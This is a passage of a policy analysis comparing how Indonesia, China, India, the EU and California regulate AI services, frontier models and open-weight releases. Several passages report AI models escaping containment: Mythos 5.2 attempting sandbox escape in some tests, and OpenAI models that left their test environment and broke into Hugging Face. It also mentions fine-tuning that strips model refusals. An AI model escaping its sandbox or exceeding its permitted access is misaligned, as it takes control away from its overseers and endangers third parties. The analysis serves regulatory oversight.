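Operators can also evade blocks, especially if they do not want to operate lawfully. Griffiths wants clearer powers for court orders to cover mirror sites, which are copies of a blocked site at new addresses, without anyone having to return to court each time. Griffiths also describes a gap. A foreign site can end its breach by shutting out British users, then easily let them back in later, and Ofcom may struggle to collect a fine if the site has no assets in Britain.

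X is a poor model for anonymous "undressing" sites. Unlike them, it is a large company with a registered business in Indonesia and advertisers who care about its reputation, so it had reasons to answer regulators' letters.

### Cloudflare and shared infrastructure

Indonesia's dispute with Cloudflare provides a measure of how often site operators evade blocking. Cloudflare, an American company, relays traffic between websites and their visitors to speed it up and protect the sites from attack, so visitors see Cloudflare's network address instead of the site's own. MLex's *Indonesia warns Cloudflare* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the communications ministry said more than 76 per cent of 10,000 online gambling sites it had examined used Cloudflare to mask their addresses and avoid blocking.

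The figure shows how common the technique is, but not that Cloudflare sought out gambling sites. A large share of all websites use Cloudflare, so many gambling operators would probably have chosen it anyway. The figure also counts sites, not the Indonesians who reached them.

The ministry reprimanded Cloudflare for not registering as an electronic system operator and threatened to cut off access. Sabar argued that the lack of registration made it harder to coordinate action against prohibited content. This is a reasonable case for registration, since a registered Cloudflare would have a contact person and a duty to answer takedown orders. But the threat would be hard to carry out because many unrelated sites can share one Cloudflare address. A provider that blocks the address to stop a casino may also cut off a shop or a newspaper, and blocking all of Cloudflare would affect far more unrelated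 sites.

AI services create a similar dependency. If the ministry blocked a developer's API, it would disrupt every Indonesian product that called the model directly from users' phones, including those of properly registered operators. Products that call the model from a server abroad would keep working. The block would affect businesses based on where their servers are, regardless of whether they broke the law.

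### Which companies face the sanction

Governments cannot pursue every service, so it is sensible to start with the most harmful, and Grok was a good candidate in January 2026. Enforcement over a longer period is harder to defend. Roshali (2026) reported in *Belum Mendaftar, 7 PSE Ini Terancam Diblokir Komdigi* that the seven unregistered operators Indonesia threatened to block in September were mostly transport companies. Their offence was failing to register. X was registered but ran a service that made sexual images of children, and it regained access by writing a letter.

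Before opening its case against X, the British regulator Ofcom had fined a smaller and easier target, an AI "nudification" site that lacked robust age checks. A missing age check is much simpler and quicker to prove than an inadequate risk assessment by a global platform, and X can afford to contest every step.

Trade pressure makes large American companies harder to sanction. The US Trade Representative has listed Indonesia's registration rule in its yearly survey of foreign trade barriers, so a dispute with one company can turn into a trade dispute with the United States. Vergnolle writes that European regulators face intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act. Musk has also been a close ally of President Trump. There is no public evidence that any of this shortened the Asian blocks or delayed the European case, which has so far taken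 no longer than the one against Temu. But the threat of tariffs gives officials a reason to prefer a written commitment to a fine.

EU legislators have given regulators a more direct power. A ban on AI systems that produce sexualised deepfakes took effect on 2 December 2026, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). Because the ban applies to the AI system itself, regulators need not argue about whether a picture counts as a user's post, a question that has taken up much of the effort under the older laws. Someone will still have to test the apps, and Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is better than enforcing the existing ones vigorously.

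### Demands that officials can check

The platform regimes were effective in getting X to respond. X answered Malaysia's notices within days, met Ofcom's deadline, attended a meeting with Malaysian officials and sent Indonesia a written plan. Governments can also enforce orders to remove a particular post or withdraw a feature from users in their country, because officials can check whether the company has complied.

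Regulators were much less able to establish facts that only the company knew. Malaysia's licence requirement depended on X's user numbers, and in January 2025 Fahmi said that the commission needed more time to verify the company's claim. A year later the minister was still citing the figure X had reported. The commission could have demanded the underlying records or ordered its own survey, but a company has no reason to help with either when its user count determines whether it needs a licence.

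The EU's risk assessments require far more information, but they failed in a different way. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The reports discussed the protection of minors mainly in terms of age checks and access to the platform, so they could look fairly thorough while omitting the feature that caused the scandal. Vergnolle also recounts that internal documents suggest Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which would have been more useful for a regulator to know than the "low risk" rating.

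X could argue that Grok is a separate service from another company, and that X's reports needed to cover only the social network. Vergnolle examined how the companies and products are connected and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's own service or a "related system" that X had to assess. This reading is stronger for the Grok account that replies to posts on X, since its pictures appear among everything else that users see there, and more debatable for the stand-alone app. The Commission's decision will therefore also affect how much of its ChatGPT service OpenAI has to assess.

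Until then, the quickest way to check whether X has kept its promises is to give Grok a photograph and a request and look at the result, as the Reuters reporters did. Chinese officials test chatbots before launch through accounts that companies set up for them. Indonesia and Malaysia had a similar chance to test Grok before they lifted their blocks, when X most needed their approval, but neither appears to have published a test.

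## What these regimes miss about model capabilities

Platform rules in Indonesia, China, India and the European Union deal with who runs a service, how many people use it, and what it says or shows. The gravest concerns about advanced models are that they might find and exploit flaws in software, help someone make a biological weapon, or pursue a task in ways their developers did not intend and cannot stop. None of the four regimes prescribes capability evaluations, which test for such abilities. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in January checked what the service would produce on request, but a test like theirs would not show whether the same model could break into a company's network.

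A model can pass a test of its content and still be able to attack a power company, or fail one by insulting a politician while being very poor at hacking. A more capable model is usually better at following its developer's instructions about what to refuse, so it may score better in China's assessment than its predecessor while being able to do more damage.

Content rules catch some dangerous capabilities because instructions for making a weapon are text. They are much less useful against agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running commands on a computer, because an agent that breaks into a network may return only a note to its user saying that it has finished.

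### Two laws written for models

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are examples of rules on capabilities. Both begin with computing power, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold. A developer above it can argue that its model lacks such capabilities, but it must still notify the Commission. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the notice is due within two weeks of the developer reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a model while it is still being trained.

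The developer has four further duties, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it cause harm. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The Act does not list the abilities to test. That guidance comes from a voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to demonstrate compliance. According to Georgetown University's CSET, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must report an incident within two to 15 days, depending on its severity, update the authorities every four weeks, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025),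 a campaign group on AI risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Heavier duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year (Mayer Brown, 2025). These companies must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

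Neither California's law nor the EU's requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. California lets the company decide which tests to run and what result would be unacceptable. The EU's code is more specific, but the company still does most of the assessment.

The computing power used to train a model is a crude measure of its capability, since developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount. But a company knows this figure before launch, while it can count users only afterwards. Regulators rely on the company for both figures. Malaysia could not check how many users X had, and the EU would have similar trouble checking a training run in an American data centre without the developer's records.

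Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand those records and other documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Digital Services Act allows 6 per cent, so a company risks a larger fine for failing in its duties as a large search engine than for failing to test its most dangerous model. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that officials could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

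Enforcement is at an early stage. The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these duties, sent its first requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In California, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company large enough to owe the heavier duties.

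### The regimes compared

The table sets the four platform instruments beside the two model laws.

| Field | Indonesia's form | China's filing assessment | India's fallibility label | EU Digital Services Act | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the duty starts | People in Indonesia can use the service | The company offers the service to the public | The company offers an under-tested or unreliable model | 45 million monthly EU users | 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | 10^26 operations |
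| What officials learn about the model | Nothing | Its type, training data and test scores | Nothing | Whatever the company includes in its risk assessment | Design, training and computing power, on request | The developer's published framework and reports |
| Tests for hacking or weapons ability | None | None; 31 content risks | None | None prescribed | Adversarial testing; the code names the risks | The developer's own assessment |
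| Reports of harm caused by the model | None | Illegal content the company finds | None | No general duty | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours |
| Stronger model under the same name | No duty | In-house reassessment if the update is "important" | No duty | New assessment if the change may be critical | Evaluation and risk duties apply | New public report if the model is new or substantially modified |
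| Internal use | Outside | Exempt | Outside | Outside | Partly covered | Summaries of risk assessments go to the state |

China's column has the most detail of the four platform regimes, almost all of it about text and images. Indonesia's form includes a promise to test the system before use, under Article 3 of the Ministry of Communication and Informatics regulation, but registrants don't have to report the results, and a test showing only that the login page works would probably satisfy it.

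India's label warns users that a model may be wrong, so the case for it weakens as models improve, even though more capable models can also be more dangerous. For example, a model that completes every attack it attempts would count as quite reliable under the advisory.

The EU's Digital Services Act is the least clear-cut case. The risks that OpenAI must assess for ChatGPT include harm to public security, and an auditor could reasonably ask whether that covers help with cyberattacks. But the duty applies only to services with large audiences, and one skilled attacker can do great harm with a tool that hardly anyone else uses.

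### One model under two names

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Mythos is for organisations that apply through verification programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. Mythos found more software vulnerabilities than any other Anthropic model, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026).

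An Indonesian registration would list Claude's website and app, the number of Indonesian users and a brief description of the service. It would not show that a less restricted version exists or who has it. In India, both versions could carry the same notice that answers may be wrong.

The Chinese case is hypothetical because Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China. Fable would need a filing there as a public chatbot. Mythos might not need one, because its users are vetted organisations and the Interim Measures cover services offered to the public. The filing process would then cover the safer version but possibly not the more dangerous one. The EU's user threshold has a similar effect, since a product that its developer limits to a few organisations will never have 45 million users.

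Testing Fable through an ordinary account would also reveal little about the underlying model. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June, its safeguards passed queries on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. If Fable 5.2 works in the same way, an official who asks it about hacking may be grading a different model's answer. Such testing is fine for checking what the public can get, which is the purpose of China's test accounts, but it would badly mislead anyone trying to find out what the model could do once a user got past the safeguards or gained access to Mythos.

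Both model laws avoid the problem because their duties apply to the model. Anthropic has one model to assess, no matter how many of its products use that model. An evaluation meant to find systemic risks also has to test the model with its safeguards off, or the result will depend on filters that someone may later defeat.

Anthropic measures some of this itself. Gangwar reports that in tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain the model), Mythos 5.2 tried to escape in about 3.1 per cent of scenarios, against 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These results would be useful to a regulator concerned about models acting without supervision, but none of the platform forms has a place to report them.

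Safeguards still matter, and a regulator has good reason to treat Fable and Mythos differently because most people will only ever use Fable. An adequate record would have to show that the two products share a model, which safeguards each has, and who can get the version without them.

### A stronger model behind the same name

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that models try to break into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had strengthened the network's security and had not deliberately planted a way in.

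*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the cyber range used in the test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, but the medians were 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

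These numbers overstate what an ordinary ChatGPT user could do. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were working against them, and a setup error gave them more starting access than intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also suggests a smaller jump. On challenges that use real software and hardware, the success rate on hard tasks rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved a task in the most difficult class. Even so, both tests found a large improvement from one generation of models to the next.

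If OpenAI put a newer model behind ChatGPT and kept the same name and address, no entry on its Indonesian registration form would change, so it would have nothing to report. In China, a company in OpenAI's position might reassess the update, but the assessment would again count bad answers, and a model that had become far better at hacking could pass with a higher score than before.

From the end of December, the EU's platform rules might require OpenAI to assess the change in advance, since a model that can break into hardened networks could well have a critical impact on public security. But OpenAI would first judge for itself whether it had to, and it could argue that hacking has little to do with web search.

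The AI Act leaves much less room for argument. OpenAI does not publish its training figures, but GPT-6.2 Astra is almost certainly above the threshold, so the company has to evaluate it and reduce the risks it finds. If OpenAI relies on the code of practice, it must assess cyber offence specifically. California requires a new public report for each new model or substantial modification. Both laws would therefore apply to an update that Indonesia's would not cover at all.

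The strongest restraint in 2026 came from OpenAI itself. In August it delayed Astra after the model reached critical hacking ability in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model about a week later with its own "Critical" rating for cyber capability. The institute, a research body with no power to stop a release, published its findings after the launch. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test range to last much longer. A legal requirement to pass a fixed test would have the same problem, because officials may spend months building a test that the next model makes obsolete.

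### Models used only inside the company

For some time before release, OpenAI had a model with critical hacking ability that only its staff and testers could use. No platform registry would have listed it, because all four regimes cover services offered to other people.

This matters more because the risks can reach beyond the company. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to the business news outlet Yicai. The Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until days after the break-in.

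Those powers might not have covered the tests anyway. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a systemic-risk model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, even for purely internal processes. But the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. A company that uses an unreleased model to handle its customers' accounts is clearly putting it into service, but one whose engineers use it to write code for the next model can call that development.

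The Commission's later FAQ leaves the matter unsettled. It mentions internal use that is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights, but does not repeat that systemic-risk models lose the exemption. The 2024 document's reading offers better protection, because the most capable models are the most likely to cause harm before release. A developer with its staff and computers in California could still dispute whether its model was ever in service in the EU.

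California's *SB 53* addresses internal use more directly. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law exempts these summaries and critical incident reports from public records requests, so a company can describe a weakness without revealing it to attackers.

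The duty is modest because the company assesses itself, sends only a summary, and could leave out whatever it failed to look for, as X left Grok out of its risk reports. But the law protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives officials a second source of information. AI developers in California must give the state some information about their internal models, which Chinese developers can leave out of their filings entirely.

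### How well the defences hold up

The simplest defence of these laws is that they were written for other purposes. Indonesia's officials in 2020 were thinking of shops and social networks, so it would be unfair to criticise them for failing to foresee models that break into computer networks. This defence works less well for China's filing assessment, which officials designed for generative AI from the start and revised in 2025, when such risks were already familiar. Nor does it excuse a ministry that presents registration as protecting the public, if people then take a registration number as evidence that a model is safe.

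Others object that harmful content is hurting people now, while the worst capability risks are still predictions. The Grok case supports the point about present harm, and a regulator with few staff could sensibly have dealt with abusive images of children before hypothetical biological weapons. But it is now hard to call hacking only a predicted risk, since a model in testing broke into a real platform in July 2026. States can also address both content and capabilities, as the EU does under separate laws.

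China does have voluntary frameworks on frontier risks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance and agreed to test their models for dangers. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should not cross. TC260, the committee behind the filing tests, lists loss of control and weapons misuse in its own *AI Safety Governance Framework*. In its 2024 filing document, TC260 also told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, but it set no test for either.

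Chinese specialists clearly take these risks seriously, so China's concerns go beyond censorship. But judging by the published filing rules, a company can ignore all these frameworks and still receive its filing number. The EU's code is also voluntary, but a developer that declines to sign it must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting a binding duty. The Chinese frameworks could fill the gap only if they were similarly tied to the filing procedure.

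The best defence of these regimes is that a registry gives the state a contact at each company and staff who know the industry, and that officials can add capability rules later. The strength of this defence depends on the registry. India's advisories produced no list. Indonesia gained a phone number and a way to summon a company, which would help in an emergency. China has far more, including officials who already test models before launch and a record of which filed model each registered application uses.

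That record would be useful if a government ever had to withdraw a model. The Commission can order a recall under a law written for models, but it would have to learn from the developer which European products depend on the model. Chinese officials could use their registry, which was built for content control, to look up most of the public products that depend on a model.

However, regulators that have the staff to test model capabilities will not necessarily do so. China has had its testing procedure for about three years, and the 2025 standard kept the same 31 content risks. Officials who have spent their time grading answers about history may also be poorly prepared to judge a model's ability to attack a network. AISI needed five months and a security firm's help to simulate such an attack.

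Most governments do not need to build such a test themselves. A model has the same abilities in Jakarta as in London, so Indonesia's ministry could read AISI's published results and act on them. But it would need to know which model each registered service runs, which its form does not record. Requiring operators to give the model's name and version and report every change would be a very small burden. This requirement would work only while an operator controls the model and answers truthfully, and it would not cover a model whose weights are already on other people's computers.

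## What happens to models released with open weights

Registration, filing and designation all require an operator. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run their own copies, which the developer does not operate. A popular release can create thousands of operators unknown to officials. If only a few people download a model and experiment with it on their own computers, its release may create none.

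### Four parties

Platform rules could apply to four parties. The developer trains the model and publishes the weights. A hosting site, such as Hugging Face, stores the files and lets anyone download them. A service company runs the weights on servers and offers the public a chatbot or an API. A home user runs a copy privately.

A company can both publish model weights and run a chatbot, as DeepSeek does. China's registry lists DeepSeek because of the chatbot.

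*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that by March 2026 people had published more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Any of them could power several services.

Home users matter less for the largest models, because few have the hardware to run them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to the investor Tunguz. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte graphics card. But a gaming PC can run smaller models, including an image generator that can make people in photographs appear nude.

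### China: one model, two procedures

China's Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public, and publishing a model's weights does not appear to be such a service, because the weights generate nothing until someone runs them. The earlier rules on deep synthesis come closer to covering it, because a publisher could count as a "technical supporter" of the products that others build on its model. Whether these rules apply to open weights has had little practical importance for the big developers, who have to file for their own chatbots anyway.

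Open release matters more to companies that use the weights. Suppose a Chinese firm wants to offer schoolchildren a homework helper based on DeepSeek. If it sends their questions to DeepSeek's API, it can usually register with the local cyberspace office, because DeepSeek has already filed the model. If it downloads the model and runs it on its own servers, Sabio expects it to need the full filing, even if it has not changed the weights. It would then have to produce a safety assessment and test accounts, although the CAC has already accepted DeepSeek's filing for the same model.

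The difference makes sense. DeepSeek filters what its API returns and can suspend users who misuse it. A firm that runs the weights itself gets the model without those filters and can retrain it, so officials can't assume that its copy behaves like the service they tested. But because the rule requires more paperwork for the free model than for the paid one, it also gives small firms a reason to send children's questions to a large AI company instead of keeping them in-house.

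Foreign open models face a further obstacle in China, where Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers to use foundation models from lawful sources. In 2024, TC260-003 specified that anyone building on a third party's model should use a filed one, and Meta does not appear to have filed its open-weight Llama models in China. This was awkward for the many Chinese labs that had initially built on Meta's models, as *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, recounts. A lab could still copy Llama's published design, train its own weights from scratch and file the result as its own model.

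The 2025 national standard dropped the explicit restriction, so a company could in principle file a service built on Llama. But the company would have to document training data that only Meta knows in full, and Sabio lists getting help from a foreign model's owner as a common difficulty. These obstacles now matter little to Chinese companies, because most of the best open models are Chinese.

Hugging Face has been unreachable from mainland China without a VPN since 2023, and the Chinese authorities have not publicly explained why. Developers there use mirror sites or domestic equivalents such as Alibaba's ModelScope and Gitee AI, and Chinese labs often upload their models to both Hugging Face and ModelScope. ModelScope has also carried copies of Llama, so the rule on filed models limited what companies could build for the public but did not keep Llama's weights out of the country.

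The filing rules do not require a site that only stores weights to file. The state can control such a site more easily by ordering a Chinese company to delete a model.

### China's export controls

China leads in open-weight models even though it has the most burdensome regulatory procedure for chatbots. In August, BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, counted four Chinese models among the top five.

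BOFIT explains that Chinese developers publish their models' weights in the hope of winning market share and then selling cloud and support services to businesses that build on the models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that a chip shortage makes it hard for these developers to serve many users while training their next model. Publishing the weights lets customers run the models on their own hardware.

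In 2026 the Chinese government began considering controls on the weights themselves. Officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the options covered both open and closed models, with simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones.

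On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only under licence. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer any of the 23 abroad. The ministries took comments until 15 November and do not appear to have issued a final list by early December.

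The draft export rules are almost the opposite of the filing rules, because they apply to the model file rather than the service. According to the commerce ministry's spokesperson, a company that installs a restricted model on servers abroad is exporting the technology, but one that offers it to foreigners through an API, website or app is not.

Under the draft, a company that open-sources restricted AI technology would automatically receive a licence, and technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would fall outside the controls. However, the draft would ban exports of technology for creating malicious code with AI, and would restrict AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. These controls apply to abilities, whereas the filing tests check content. The spokesperson says most entries have specific technical thresholds, but it is hard to see how officials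 would enforce the malicious code ban without also covering general models that program well.

The registration form is also poorly suited to open releases because it requires the recipient's details and the destination country, and anyone anywhere can download them.

Within about a week, companies had found a way to keep releasing their models. Yicai's *MINIMAX* (2026) reports that the AI company MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange it had registered the open release and foreign licensing of several recent and forthcoming models. DeepSeek also registered, and a social media account linked to the state broadcaster assured companies that they could continue "their commercialization efforts as usual", according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its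 open AI (yet)* (2026), interprets the draft as a signal from Beijing that it can stop the flow of open models. Registration takes a few days now, but the authorities could later refuse it without changing the rules much.

### Indonesia

Individuals can be operators under the Ministry of Communication and Informatics' Regulation 5/2020, but a student who runs a model on a laptop has no portal, site or app to register. If the student puts the model on a public web page for classmates, the regulation's wording probably covers it, and the student would have to declare a server address and a business model before classmates use it. The ministry is unlikely to pursue so small a case, although the regulation lets members of the public report unregistered operators.

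Hugging Face sells paid accounts and computing time to users worldwide, so it fits the purpose that covers trade in services. The case would be weaker for a site that offered only free downloads, because the purpose that mentions downloading is limited to paid content, and the one on supplying information lists writing, images, audio, video and games but not model weights. Weights may not even count as "electronic information", because that term requires something people can understand, and nobody can read a model's weights that way.

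A developer who only uploads a model's weights to someone else's site has the best argument for falling outside Indonesia's registration requirement, because the person who runs the model supplies the devices that make up the electronic system. Blocking Hugging Face to reach one such developer would cut Indonesian programmers off from every other model on the site, much as blocking Cloudflare would cut off unrelated websites.

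### India

India's advisory of 1 March 2024 required permission for unreliable models available to users on the Indian internet. The wording applied whether or not the developer ran the model as a service, so it also covered free downloads.

MeitY had addressed the letter to intermediaries and platforms, so the burden fell on the hosting site. Hugging Face stores files for the people who upload them, which makes it much more clearly an intermediary than any chatbot company. Read literally, the letter would have required it to seek permission for every unreliable model among the hundreds of thousands it already hosted, or to block Indian users from those models. Chandrasekhar's exemption for start-ups might have reassured small developers but gave little guidance to the site hosting their models.

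The advisory alarmed developers. Pratik Desai, whose company KissanAI builds models for Indian farmers, called it "terrible and demotivating". The ministry withdrew the permission requirement before anyone could test how it applied to downloads.

The replacement kept the label that warns a model may be wrong. A developer can put that warning on the download page, but whoever builds an app from the weights decides whether the app's users see it. Marks on synthetic images have the same weakness if separate code adds them after the model makes the image, because anyone running the weights can delete that code.

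The labelling duties in the amended IT Rules of February 2026 apply to services that let people create synthetic media. They probably cover a company that runs an open image generator for the public, and may cover demos that people can use on a hosting site. They would not cover a stored model file, because the file does not create media by itself.

### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU regulates the hosting site and the developer under separate laws. Under the Digital Services Act, Hugging Face is a hosting service and, because it makes users' files public, an online platform. These categories fit Hugging Face far better than ChatGPT because users supply the files, each file has a web address that a complainant can cite, and the site can delete a file on request.

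It is harder to say when a model is illegal material. A model built to undress people in photographs is probably an easy case, because the EU now bans such systems. A general model that can also write malicious code is lawful, so a site that received a complaint about it would have nothing to remove.

The AI Act applies to the developer. Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market must write technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts developers from the first two duties, but not the others, if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on its use. Developers outside the EU who meet these conditions also do not have to appoint a representative there.

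The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of a very powerful open model still has to evaluate it and reduce its risks. The licence also has to be open. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that allow only non-commercial use or restrict services above a certain size. Meta's Llama licence would not qualify, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta.

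Most people who modify a model do not take on the duties of a model provider. Under the same guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of that. The Act's threshold is meant to exempt businesses that adapt a model to their own documents, but it also exempts people who remove the safeguards.

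Duties that continue after release are also hard to meet. A developer can detect a serious incident on its own API, but it receives no logs from other people's servers. The Commission could order a developer to withdraw a model, and hosting sites could delete the file, but copies would survive. When the AI company Runway deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, other users' copies remained available.

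### From upload to laptop

DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Within about a month, Perplexity retrained it to answer questions about Chinese politics that the original avoided, and published the result as R1 1776. Many people would call that an improvement, but the same method can remove a model's refusals to write malware. The table follows such a model from its first upload, assuming it has no systemic risk.

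| Step | Indonesia | China | India | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer uploads the weights to a public site | Site probably registers; developer probably need not | No filing for the file; export registration if it contains a listed technology | Site is an intermediary; developer probably is not | Site owes hosting duties; developer owes the reduced AI Act duties |
| A company runs the model as a public chatbot | Company registers | Company files in full | Company may be an intermediary | AI Act duties on the chatbot; search engine duties if it searches the web |
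| A hobbyist removes the refusals and republishes it | Only the site | No filing for the altered file | Only the site | Usually only the site |
| Someone runs the altered copy at home | No duty to register | No filing | No duty as an intermediary | No duty under either law as an operator |

No regime imposes duties at the last step, and at the third step the duties fall mainly on a site that may not know what the hobbyist changed. The hobbyist can also rename the file, so a search for the original developer's name may not find it.

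Platform law applies again if the home user posts the results. If someone uploads an abusive image made on a private computer to X, India's two-hour deadline for removing such images applies regardless of which model made it. Intermediary law works better here than it does for chatbots, because a user provided the content. It does not help if someone uses the model to break into a company's network and posts nothing.

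### Whether registration chills open releases

Chinese companies have become the leading publishers of open models since China's filing procedure took effect in 2023, and Luong finds that most Chinese labs release their source code and weights. If registration discouraged developers from publishing weights, the effect should be clearest in China.

This is good evidence that filing does not stop large companies from publishing models. The evidence is weaker for smaller companies, because nobody can count the models that developers decided to keep private. The filing duty falls mainly on services, so any chilling effect should appear among companies that would run open models for the public. Registrations have recently outnumbered filings in the CAC's figures, which is consistent with such an effect, though cheap APIs could also explain it.

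Uncertainty about the rules may discourage companies more than registration paperwork does. The founder of a Chinese start-up that sells abroad told Cailian Press's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) that smaller companies had long had to judge for themselves what was allowed, so they had been cautious overseas. The founder expected the two registrations to give others an example to follow. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one unnamed founder and a Chinese business outlet is unlikely to criticize a new export rule harshly. Still, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download within a week of the draft rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), so the announcement did not immediately halt releases.

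The clearest case of a company withholding weights is Meta's, which said in 2024 that it would not release its multimodal Llama models in Europe and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The main dispute at the time was over training on Europeans' personal data, so data protection law deterred the release. In India, developers complained loudly about the permission requirement, but it lasted only two weeks, too short to show whether they would have stopped publishing.

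### Whether open weights make registration pointless

A person who wants to avoid a registered chatbot can download an open-weight model instead, and no registry will record the download. Some critics would conclude that registration burdens honest companies without reaching anyone else.

Webster thinks Beijing has little reason to fear open models as a tool of revolt. The best models can need hardware worth millions of dollars, and Chinese developers build some political restrictions into the weights. A dissident who got past both obstacles would still have to reach an audience through platforms that verify users' identities and monitor their posts, so officials can tolerate private copies of the models.

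The argument also applies to ordinary consumer protection. Most people use AI through an app run by a company that has an address, customers and something to lose. Registration can still help officials reach that company when its chatbot gives children dangerous advice. A downloadable version changes this only for users determined enough to set it up.

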